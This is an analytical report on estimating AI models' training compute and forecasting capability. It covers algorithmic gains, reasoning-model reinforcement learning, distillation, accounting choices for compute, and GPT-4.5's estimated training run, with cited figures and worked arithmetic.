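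Adding the yearly improvement directly to a model's expected capability is safer than first converting it into effective compute, because the conversion depends heavily on k. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods add about 0.3 capability units a year at fixed compute (range 0.1 to 0.5), or about 8 points a year on the ECI (range 3 to 13). The forecaster should count only the years since the models used to fit the curve came out, because the curve already includes earlier gains. GPT-4 scored 1.60, so a model trained with the same compute two years later would be expected to reach about 2.2. The range is 1.8, the level of the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to 2.6, slightly below GPT-5.

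## Adjusting for post-training and inference-time compute

A yearly adjustment for better methods works best when progress is gradual. In September 2024 there was a large, sudden improvement when OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model. o1 scored 74% on AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students, while GPT-4o, its earlier general-purpose model, scored about 9%. Epoch AI estimates that o1's reasoning training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, so a forecaster who looked only at training FLOP would have expected almost no change.

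Until then, counting only pretraining compute had been enough for most purposes, because it made up nearly all of a model's training compute. Post-training raised scores, often by a lot, but developers mostly used similar techniques, so a curve fitted to released models probably already included their typical effect.

### What post-training could do before reasoning models

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures these techniques by their compute-equivalent gain, which here means how many times more training compute a model would need to score as well without the technique.

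The team ran no experiments and took its scores from published papers. It could usually establish only a minimum gain, by finding a small model with the technique that beat a larger model without it. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 took about 20 times more compute to train, so the gain on those tests is at least 20-fold.

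| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training compute | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on facts and arithmetic | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting the model to think step by step | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | over 26 on a maths benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on clean scientific text, then taking a majority vote | over 6 on science, over 2,000 on maths | 10% | over 16 times (science), over 64 times (maths) |
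| Fine-tuning on human instructions and preferences (InstructGPT) | over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.3% | unchanged |

Davidson and colleagues found mostly gains above 5, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. They had little confidence in any single figure but thought the figures were informative together. The InstructGPT row shows why nobody should multiply a model's training compute by one of these gains. A larger pretraining run improves nearly everything, while most of these techniques improve a few kinds of task.

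### How reinforcement learning produces a reasoning model

Three of the five techniques in the table make the model use more compute while answering. Reasoning models do this too, but their developers train them to use that compute well. GPT-4 could already benefit from writing out a chain of thought, and OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives this as the reason for training later models to do it better.

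The training uses problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, writing a new chain of thought each time, and the program marks the results. Training then updates the parameters to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. Nobody has to write out the correct reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned in this way to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the current one wasn't working. All of these make the chain of thought longer.

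Mathematics suits this training because answers are easy to check. Programming suits it too, but the tasks take more work to prepare. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes SWE-rebench, which turns past changes to open-source software into training tasks. A change qualifies only if at least one automated test fails before it and every such test passes afterwards. Of 450,000 candidate changes, 21,336 qualified.

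The arithmetic of this phase differs a little from pretraining, because the model has to write the text it learns from. Writing takes about 2N FLOP per token and learning about 6N, so the total is roughly 8N for each token if the model learns from everything it writes. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* reports an estimate that DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, generated about 2 trillion tokens in this phase. With 37 billion active parameters:

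8 × 37e9 × 2e12 = 5.9e23 FLOP

This agrees with the published estimate of about 6e23 FLOP, roughly 20% of the compute DeepSeek used to pretrain the base model. The improvement was large relative to the compute used. R1-Zero, which was trained from the same base model, went from 10% to 71% on AIME over 8,000 training steps.

### GPT-4o and o1

OpenAI published these scores, in percent, with one attempt per question:

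| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 85.5 | 94.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| – physics questions | 59.5 | 89.4 | 92.8 |
| – chemistry questions | 40.2 | 59.9 | 64.7 |
| – biology questions | 61.6 | 65.9 | 69.2 |
| MMLU | 88.0 | 92.3 | 90.8 |

The announcement's main text gives GPT-4o 12% on AIME instead of 9.3%, which makes little difference here. Scores rose similarly in Epoch AI's own tests, from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond and from 50% to 95% on MATH Level 5. Denain's rule is that ten times the compute adds 12 points on GPQA Diamond, so 10% more training compute should have added half a point.

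The comparison isolates the effect of reasoning training and longer thinking only if both models started from the same base model. They probably did, but OpenAI didn't name o1's base in its announcement. Kourabi and Patel state as fact that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, had already made this claim about o1 in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, so the two articles aren't independent evidence. Epoch AI's best guess is that o1 shared a base with GPT-4o, but it thinks o3 may well have started from a later model, GPT-4.1.

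Extra inference-time compute wouldn't have been enough without the training. When OpenAI had GPT-4o answer each AIME question 64 times and took the most common answer, its score rose only from 9% to 13%.

The gains were also uneven. o1 improved by 33 points on GPQA's physics questions but only 8 on biology. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-4o to o1-preview on some writing tasks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* reports modest scores on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

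### What reasoning training is worth in pretraining compute

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. As in imputation, it uses an S-shaped curve to infer compute from a benchmark score, but this curve is fitted to OpenAI's GPT models. On GPQA Diamond, o1's score corresponds to about 9 times GPT-4o's compute.

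Epoch AI repeated the calculation with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that the newer model is the older one plus reasoning training. Estimates of the gain ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central value of about 10x. Because Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, Epoch AI could separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer thinking. The two contributed about equally, so a tenfold gain is roughly a threefold gain from each.

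In its article on GPT-5, Epoch AI uses illustrative dollar amounts to explain why GPT-5's training run could be smaller than GPT-4.5's. With a new method, a developer that once spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same overall performance with $20 million and $2 million, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 actually cost somewhat less than the roughly $500 million spent on Grok 4. The saving in the example also leaves out the cost of the experiments behind the new method.

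The tenfold figure depends heavily on the curve used to convert scores into compute. Epoch AI's fit ignores improvements in pretraining methods between one GPT model and the next, so it overstates how much compute contributed to their progress and may underestimate the gain from reasoning. Denain's rule, fitted across developers, is much flatter, and under it a 29-point rise on GPQA Diamond would take about 260 times as much compute (10^(29/12)). Tenfold is therefore a cautious estimate for mathematics and science.

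For some other tasks it is far too high. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked. It barely helped on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can identify where a photograph was taken, or on a test of creative writing. Scores on most other benchmarks rose by more than five points, but benchmarks tend to have clear answers that a program can check, and reasoning training needs the same kind of answers. The average benefit in ordinary use could therefore be smaller.

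Ten times the compute corresponds to roughly 10 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Adding these points to the yearly gain of about 8 would count some progress twice, because Ho and colleagues' data run into 2025 and include reasoning models. The separate correction makes sense only when the forecaster's curve and yearly gain both come from models that answer directly.

### Returns to further reinforcement learning

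A forecaster also needs to know what happens when a developer increases reinforcement learning again. OpenAI's announcement included two charts of o1's AIME accuracy, one against reinforcement learning compute and the other against inference-time compute. The points in each lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

accuracy ≈ a + b log₁₀ C

Each further gain of b points takes ten times as much compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that a steady climb on a chart with a logarithmic compute axis therefore means exponentially rising costs.

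*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, compares the slopes of the two charts, which both cover about a 100-fold range of compute. Over that range, more inference-time compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase. More reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, or 16 to 17 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

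Two later charts are consistent with this. One shows accuracy rising from 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning increased 10,000-fold in total, first in o1 and then in o3. The other shows that o3, which had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, reaches the same scores with about a third of the tokens.

Ord then extends the comparison to pretraining. Two earlier studies found that 1,000 times more inference improves performance about as much as 100 times more training. Combined with the slopes, this implies that a step like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times more reinforcement learning. Ord attributes this to how little information reinforcement learning gives the model. A pass-or-fail mark carries at most one bit, and a model may write thousands of tokens before receiving it. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an earlier essay by Ord,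 estimates that a model can gain around 3 bits from every token in pretraining.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that a few points on a chart without axis numbers are weak evidence. This is only partly fair, because Ord also found a version of the chart with relative numbers on the axis. A stronger reply is that developers have probably improved their methods since o1. In one published comparison, at much smaller scale, a newer method had more than twice the slope of a standard one. If the slope in o1's chart doubled, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute would help about as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute, and Ord's figure of 10,000 would fall to about 100.

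The millionfold figure is the weakest part of Ord's argument because it combines exchange rates from very different settings, one of them board games. Under Denain's rule, ten times the training compute adds about 17 points on MATH Level 5, close to what ten times the reinforcement learning added on AIME. AIME is the harder test, so the similarity is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that reinforcement learning needs three times as many orders of magnitude for the same gain.

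Controlled experiments are starting to provide better evidence. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the straight line with an S-shaped law:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. Both laws fitted the measured scores almost perfectly, but their forecasts were highly reliable only up to twice the compute used for fitting, and only for mathematics and average scores. Coding and planning were harder to predict. Forecasts of pretraining loss, such as OpenAI's for GPT-4, have extrapolated across much larger increases in compute.

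Pretraining still affects how good a reasoning model becomes. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found in experiments that base models with a lower loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and that the relationship became more consistent as that amount grew. But the loss doesn't measure the benefit of reasoning itself. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges in a passage reproduced in Mint's *Explained* that a chain of thought greatly increases capability without lowering the loss.

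### How much compute goes to reinforcement learning

Early gains from reinforcement learning were cheap because developers had been spending almost nothing on it. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that spending $1 million on this phase instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to spend hundreds of millions. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold adds only 9% to total training compute. If it starts at 10%, a tenfold increase makes the total 1.8 times larger, and if the two phases start with equal compute, 5.5 times larger.

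Epoch AI expected reinforcement learning to reach the scale of the largest training runs within about a year of early 2025 if it kept growing tenfold every few months. After that, it could grow only as fast as training compute as a whole. The available figures show how far different developers had got:

| Model | Share of pretraining compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | under 0.01% | Training steps and a guessed answer length |
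| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | under 1% | Chip-hours from Nvidia |
| o1 (OpenAI) | probably under 10% | Epoch AI's judgement |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 20% | Estimated tokens |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | probably under 5%, all post-training | Kourabi and Patel |
| Qwen models (Alibaba) | about 5%, all post-training | Kourabi and Patel |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | about 100% | Chart from xAI's launch |

The first two models also learned from reasoning text generated by stronger models, so their low shares are weak evidence of what a frontier model needs.

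xAI's chart is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's totals, 4.6e26 FLOP for Grok-3 and about 5e26 for Grok 4. If Grok 4 used as much pretraining as Grok-3 and then as much again for reinforcement learning, its total should be about 9e26. The chart may measure chip-time, which would overstate the FLOP if chips run less efficiently during reinforcement learning.

There is little evidence from 2026. In January, Kourabi and Patel wrote that Google had increased post-training for Gemini 3 but still used little compared with other leading developers. This is hard to reconcile with Ord's November 2025 view that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were each probably close to spending as much on post-training as on pre-training.

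*Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article from the technology consultancy Digital Applied, claims that post-training compute now exceeds pretraining compute at frontier labs. Its clearest example is Cursor's coding model Composer 1.5, which reportedly used more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining its base model. This doesn't show that the same is true at OpenAI or Anthropic, because a company with a smaller base model needs far less post-training compute to exceed its pretraining compute.

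Reinforcement learning's share of a 2026 flagship's training compute could plausibly be anywhere from several percent to more than half. An estimate from chips and days, like the one for GPT-6 Astra, covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning but doesn't show the split. If half the run went to reinforcement learning, treating the whole estimate as pretraining would double the pretraining figure, an error no larger than the one from not knowing the number format. An estimate from parameters and pretraining tokens would leave out the reinforcement learning half.

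### Comparing models at the same cost per task

A reasoning model can get a range of scores with the same training compute. In OpenAI's chart, o1 scores from about 20% to 80% on AIME, depending on how much compute it uses to answer. OpenAI's headline figure of 74% comes from the highest setting. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised it to 83%, and using a trained scoring model to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%. These two methods used about 64 and 1,000 times the compute of a single answer. Tools can also raise scores without more training.

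A comparison between two models therefore has to hold the cost per task constant. At 30 points for each tenfold increase, a model that uses three times as much inference-time compute as its rival gains about 14 points on AIME in the middle of the range. A lead of that size may reflect only a longer chain of thought. The best way to compare models is to run each one at several settings and plot its score against cost, which shows how well it scores at a given cost and how much it costs to reach a given score.

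Cost in dollars is usually the most practical measure of inference-time compute. Token counts can mislead because a token from a model with more active parameters takes more compute, and outsiders rarely know the number of parameters. But prices include the seller's margin and change quickly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Because GPT-5.2 cost more per token, the total cost fell only about threefold. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed level of capability generally falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year, so a cost limit needs a date.

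The correction for a new reasoning model depends on which models the forecaster's curve was fitted to. If they were reasoning models running at a similar cost per task, the curve needs no correction for the shift to reasoning. If they answered without reasoning first, the forecaster can multiply the new model's training compute by about 10 for mathematics, science and programming, or by about 3 if the new model will run without extended thinking. The multiplier should stay close to 1 for creative writing and for identifying where photographs were taken.

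## Small budgets, distillation and the compute that goes uncounted

A developer can give a model reasoning ability without reinforcement learning by training it on the answers of a model that already reasons. This is a form of distillation, in which a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually larger. A distilled model can score far above what its training compute would predict, because its FLOP count excludes the teacher's compute. The low prices quoted for some well-known models leave out other costs too.

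### How distillation works

In ordinary pretraining, the model learns from the one token that came next in the text. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of distillation in which the student learns from the teacher's probabilities instead. Both models process the same text and assign a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and training adjusts the student's parameters to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. If a sentence ends in "sofa", ordinary training rewards only "sofa". The teacher might also give "chair" 30% and "of" almost nothing, so the student learns about many possible continuations from a single example.

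In a simpler version of distillation, the teacher writes text and the student trains on it in the ordinary way. This doesn't require the teacher's probabilities, so a developer can use a rival's model as the teacher through the rival's paid service.

The full cost has three parts. With the usual approximations, it is:

C ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

N_S and N_T are the parameter counts of the student and the teacher, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens they are trained on. The first term is the compute used to train the student, the second is the compute the teacher uses to process the student's training text, and the third is the compute used to train the teacher.

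Suppose a 7-billion-parameter student model trains on 1 trillion tokens, which takes 4.2e22 FLOP. If its teacher has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, training the teacher took 5.9e23 FLOP, and producing its probabilities for the student's tokens takes another 1.4e23. The student's own training is then only about 5% of the total, but according to Epoch AI, it is usually the only part that regulations count.

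Busbridge's team trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation beat ordinary training only up to a certain training budget for the student, and only if the teacher already existed or had other uses. When the team counted the teacher's training as part of a single student's compute, ordinary training always reached a lower loss for the same total compute. Beyond a certain point, improving the teacher made the student worse, because a weak student couldn't imitate a strong teacher well.

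### DeepSeek-V3, R1 and the distilled models

DeepSeek-V3's famous $5.6 million cost covers only the official training run. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) multiplies 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and notes that the result excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes the training of the R1-series model whose reasoning DeepSeek distilled into V3 during post-training. V3 took about 3.3e24 FLOP and scored 59% on GPQA Diamond in December 2024, well above the 50% of GPT-4o's May version but below the 73% OpenAI had reported for o1-preview in September.

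*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) puts the cost of R1 even lower, at $294,000 for 147,000 H800-hours, but this covers only the work done on top of V3's base model. Including V3 brings the total to about $5.9 million.

DeepSeek's published settings also show that the earlier estimate of 6e23 FLOP for R1's reinforcement learning was much too high. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step. Even if every answer had reached the length limit, the total would have been about 0.2 trillion tokens, or 6e22 FLOP. Scaling this up by chip-hours to cover R1's other stages gives at most about 9e22 FLOP, or 3% of V3's pretraining compute, compared with 20% under the earlier estimate.

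DeepSeek then used R1 to make six smaller models. It fine-tuned open models from Alibaba and Meta on about 805,000 examples, averaging 5,355 tokens each, for two to three passes. For the student based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, this took roughly:

6 × 32e9 × 4.3e9 × 2.5 = 2e21 FLOP

This student scored 72.6% on AIME, close to R1's 79.8%. DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning directly to the same base model for more than 10,000 steps, and it reached only 47.0%. That run generated over 5 million answers, so it probably used more compute than the fine-tuning. Most of the search for good reasoning had already happened during R1's training, and the student could learn from the results.

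### s1 and its thousand examples

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) cut the cost much further in *s1*. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 examples in 26 minutes using 16 H100 chips, which is about seven chip-hours, or $14 at $2 an hour. Even at the chips' full 16-bit speed, the run would have used less than 2.5e19 FLOP. The model's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 56.7%, while o1-preview scored 44.6%.

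The training time doesn't include the work of preparing the examples. The team collected 59,029 questions and had one of Google's Gemini reasoning models write out its reasoning and an answer to each. It removed questions that either of two Qwen models could solve, as graded by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then chose 1,000 examples from 50 subject areas, favouring long reasoning. Training on 1,000 random examples gave much worse results than training on the chosen ones, and training on all 59,000 brought no substantial gain.

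Part of the score also came from extra inference-time compute. When the model was about to stop reasoning, the team's program could add the word "Wait" to make it continue. Controlling the length of its reasoning raised the AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%, or two more correct answers out of 30.

Claude judged only 53.6% of the answers in the training set to be correct, so the examples probably taught the model to reason at length and check its work more than they taught it mathematics. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) likewise concludes that the ability to reason was already latent in the pretrained model. Pretraining that model, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, took an estimated 3.5e24 FLOP, at least 140,000 times as much as the fine-tuning. This estimate assumes that Alibaba used about 18 trillion training tokens, the number implied by Epoch AI's compute figure for Qwen2.5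 72B.

The choice of teacher model also mattered. s1 scored almost as well on AIME as its Gemini teacher, which got 60%. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes how the team then replaced Gemini's reasoning with R1's to make s1.1. Muennighoff and colleagues report that s1.1 was better than s1.

### How far behind the frontier they were

The table counts the lag from when OpenAI first reported a similar or higher AIME score. Scores are in percent.

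| Model | Released | Headline compute (FLOP) | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Lag on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3e24 | 39.2 | 59.1 | 3 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | under 1e23, plus V3's base | 79.8 | 71.5 | 1 month |
| R1's 32B student | January 2025 | 2e21, plus Qwen's base | 72.6 | 62.1 | 4 months |
| s1-32B | January 2025 | under 2.5e19, plus Qwen's base | 56.7 | 59.6 | 4 months |
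| o1, for comparison | December 2024 | undisclosed | 79.2 | 75.7 | none |

The true lags were longer, because OpenAI had these models before it published their scores. The cheaper models also compare better on AIME than on GPQA Diamond, where all four scored below o1-preview's 73.3%, a result that was already three to four months old.

Partial prices for later models can be just as misleading. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists costs of $0.53 million for MiniMax-M1, a 2025 reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, and $5.576 million for DeepSeek-V3. The smaller figure covers only three weeks of reinforcement learning, as stated in the table. MiniMax had first continued pretraining an existing model on another 7.5 trillion tokens. The model has 46 billion active parameters, so this took about 2.1e24 FLOP, which would cost around $3.3 million at $2 per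 GPU-hour and 35% utilisation. The original model's pretraining would add to that.

### Spending on research and final runs

Even the full cost of training a model leaves out the experiments that led to its training recipe. The Chinese AI companies MiniMax and Z.ai listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and their listing documents disclosed how much they had spent on compute for research and development. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares these totals with the estimated cost of the final training runs behind the companies' released models. It also includes an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI.

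| Company | Spending period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released.

The shares are rough, because Denain and Wu had to convert estimated FLOP into dollars using assumed prices and utilisation. MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the share to 12.2%, though this is too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending, which is what these shares measure, because chips sit idle more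 often during experiments.

### One model under three accounting rules

An analyst could count only the final run, add the teacher's compute, or add the experiments as well. R1's 32-billion-parameter student shows how much the choice matters. The headline figure in the first row of the table leaves out the student's pretraining, which even the final-run rule includes.

| Rule | What it adds | Total (FLOP) |
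|---|---|---|
| Headline figure | Fine-tuning on R1's examples | 2e21 |
| Final run only | Pretraining of Qwen2.5-32B | 3.5e24 |
| With the teacher | Training of V3's base model and R1 | 6.9e24 |
| With experiments | Research by Alibaba and DeepSeek | 3e25 to 7e25 |

The last row assumes that final runs made up between 9.6% and 22.6% of both companies' research compute, as they did of spending at the three companies in Denain and Wu's study. It also treats shares of spending as shares of FLOP, so the estimate is probably too high. Even so, the total could easily exceed GPT-4's 2e25 FLOP, although that figure covers only GPT-4's final run.

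Counting only the final run is usually best for forecasting, because the curves that relate compute to capability also count only the final run. Adding the teacher's compute better reflects what a developer would need if no stronger model existed, but it is hard to do consistently. R1 taught six students and also serves users directly, so counting all of its compute toward one student is too much. Busbridge and colleagues allow for this by letting the analyst count anywhere from none to all of the teacher's compute.

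It is also unclear how much of the compute behind a model's training data should count toward the model's total. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it says it didn't deliberately include synthetic data in the last phase of pretraining. A strict rule might have to count part of OpenAI's training compute toward V3's total. Microsoft's phi-4 raises a similar problem because GPT-4o wrote its synthetic text. Epoch AI estimates that generating this text took about a quarter of phi-4's pretraining compute budget. The EU's AI Act would count that compute, but the estimate doesn't include the compute used to train GPT-4o.

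Including experiments in a model's compute total comes closest to measuring the compute needed to discover a method, but experiments usually serve several models at once, and companies rarely disclose how much they use for them.

### Do cheap models refute compute as an indicator?

One reading of these results is that compute was never a good guide to capability, since a company with a small budget could almost match the leaders. DeepSeek-V3 is the strongest evidence for this view because its low FLOP count covers all of its pretraining. It used about a sixth of GPT-4's compute and outscored GPT-4o on many tests.

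But V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3- to 6-fold a year, V3's compute was equivalent to between 2.3e25 and 7.6e25 FLOP with March 2023 methods, or about one to four times GPT-4's. A forecaster who adjusted for better methods would have expected a model at least as good as GPT-4. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) also concludes that V3 is no exception to the scaling laws, but on weaker grounds. It applies standard formulas and gets 2.9e24 FLOP, close to what DeepSeek's reported chip-hours imply. This makes the reported cost more believable, but it doesn't test whether V3 scored as well as its compute predicted.

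The other reading is that matching a known result takes less compute than reaching it first. The experiment with Qwen2.5-32B supports this directly, since training on R1's answers gave a far better model than reinforcement learning on the same base. Frontier companies can also build models with little compute once they know how. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists 2.1 million H100-hours for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. V3 took more chip-hours on chips with the same peak speed.

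R1-Zero fits this second reading less well, because DeepSeek trained it without giving it another model's reasoning to imitate. Some of that reasoning could have reached the base model through web text, so DeepSeek also ran reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released a month before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own post-trained version. Copying o1's text can't explain that gain. DeepSeek may still have benefited from knowing that OpenAI had made this kind of training work, but nobody can say how many failed experiments that helped it avoid.

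The spending data are inconclusive too. If followers can skip much of the experimentation, they should spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs. MiniMax does, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation, which would fit MiniMax's higher share. The evidence of distillation by Z.ai is much weaker. Its GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude, but Denain and Wu give this little weight because GLM-5 could have picked it up from AI-written text on the web.

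The second reading still fits the evidence better. None of the four cheap models clearly beat the best existing model. R1 led o1 by 0.6 points on AIME and trailed it by four points on GPQA Diamond. Cheap models are therefore weak evidence against using compute to forecast the frontier, but they do show that a company with a small training budget may soon match a capability that others have demonstrated.

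For a distilled model, the teacher's score is often a better starting point for a forecast than the student's FLOP count. DeepSeek trained its Qwen-based students on the same examples, and their AIME scores rose from 28.9% with 1.5 billion parameters to 55.5% with 7 billion, 69.7% with 14 billion and 72.6% with 32 billion, approaching the 79.8% of their teacher, R1. Distillation may transfer some skills much better than others, so it helps to check each skill separately. The smallest student beat GPT-4o on AIME by almost 20 points but trailed it on GPQA Diamond by 16.

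## GPT-4.5: what about ten times the compute bought

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek-R1 and s1 had shown how much a developer could do on a small budget. GPT-4.5, by contrast, was the largest model OpenAI had built. It probably took at least ten times GPT-4's training compute, and it answered without a long chain of thought. No other release comes as close to showing what a frontier developer gets from more pretraining alone. Many users and commentators were disappointed, and some took the model as proof that pretraining had stalled.

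### What people expected of Orion

OpenAI's staff called the model Orion during training. In May 2024 the chief executive, Sam Altman, told them it would probably be significantly better than the company's last flagship, according to an article in the technology news site The Information, quoted in Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall*. By November, some employees who had used Orion said it improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Its language was better, but it didn't consistently beat its predecessor at programming, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*.

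Orion reportedly matched GPT-4 after 20% of its training (Gülen, 2024, *OpenAI Orion is facing scaling challenges*) or after a quarter (*Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*). A fifth of a run ten times the size of GPT-4's is already twice GPT-4's compute, so this was no sign of unusual efficiency. It wasn't a bad sign either, because a model partway through its run does worse than a finished model with the same compute.

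By OpenAI's convention, each whole number in the GPT series stands for about 100 times more compute, so the half step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 stands for about ten times more. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, defended the name on launch day in an interview with Kantrowitz (*OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, 2025). He said that OpenAI could predict from its earlier models what the next order of magnitude would bring, and that GPT-4.5 matched the prediction. Asked whether returns had started to tail off, he answered, "No, we are seeing the same returns."

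GPT-4 took about 70 times GPT-3's compute. Since capability rises with the logarithm of compute, a tenfold increase should have improved on GPT-4 by a little over half as much as GPT-4 improved on GPT-3. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, it should have raised the score from GPT-4's 1.60 to about 2.0, before any allowance for better methods. The smaller gain that employees reported was therefore roughly what a forecaster should have predicted, though "far smaller" may mean less than half the previous gain.

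OpenAI may have hoped for more from Orion. Two former employees told Fortune (2025) that the company originally intended it to be GPT-5, and Epoch AI also thinks this is likely. By the numbering convention, GPT-5 would have needed about 2e27 FLOP, far more than OpenAI's available chips could provide. A run with ten times GPT-4's compute would have justified the name only if better methods had made up the other factor of ten.

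### How much compute OpenAI used

OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's training compute. The lowest estimate, 6.4e25 FLOP, is about three times GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI inferred that figure from benchmark scores, so it can't show whether GPT-4.5 followed the trend.

Ten times GPT-4's compute would be about 2e26 FLOP. This estimate relies on the numbering convention and on Chen's remark about the next order of magnitude, both of which leave room for doubt. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 8.2e24 to 4.4e25, so ten times GPT-4 could be anywhere from 8e25 to 4.4e26. Chen also mentioned efficiency improvements, so he may have been counting those as well as compute. If better methods supplied a factor of three, compute would have grown by only about another factor of three, which would match the imputed figure.

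The hardware points to a larger run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. The geometric middle of those ranges is about 63,000 chips for 122 days. With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, that gives:

63,000 × 1e15 per second × 1.05e7 seconds × 0.4 = 2.7e26 FLOP

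The low ends of both ranges, with 30% utilisation, give 9e25, still above the imputed figure. The high ends, with 50% utilisation, give 7e26. These totals would double if OpenAI trained entirely with 8-bit numbers. *Hidden messages from OpenAI GPT 4.5 announcement* notes that the launch video mentioned low-precision training.

OpenAI's staff later described the run in a recorded discussion, and their account gives reasons why the compute estimate could be too low or too high. Amin Tootoonchian, the chief system architect, said that no single cluster had enough compute, so the company had to train across several. An estimate based on one site in Arizona could therefore miss some of the chips. But the run also went slowly at first. At one point it was projected to finish in about two years, but it sped up sharply after engineers fixed several problems. They also had to track down a fault that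 crashed the run only once in every hundred or thousand steps. Chips that sit idle or run slowly do less arithmetic, so average utilisation may have been below 40%.

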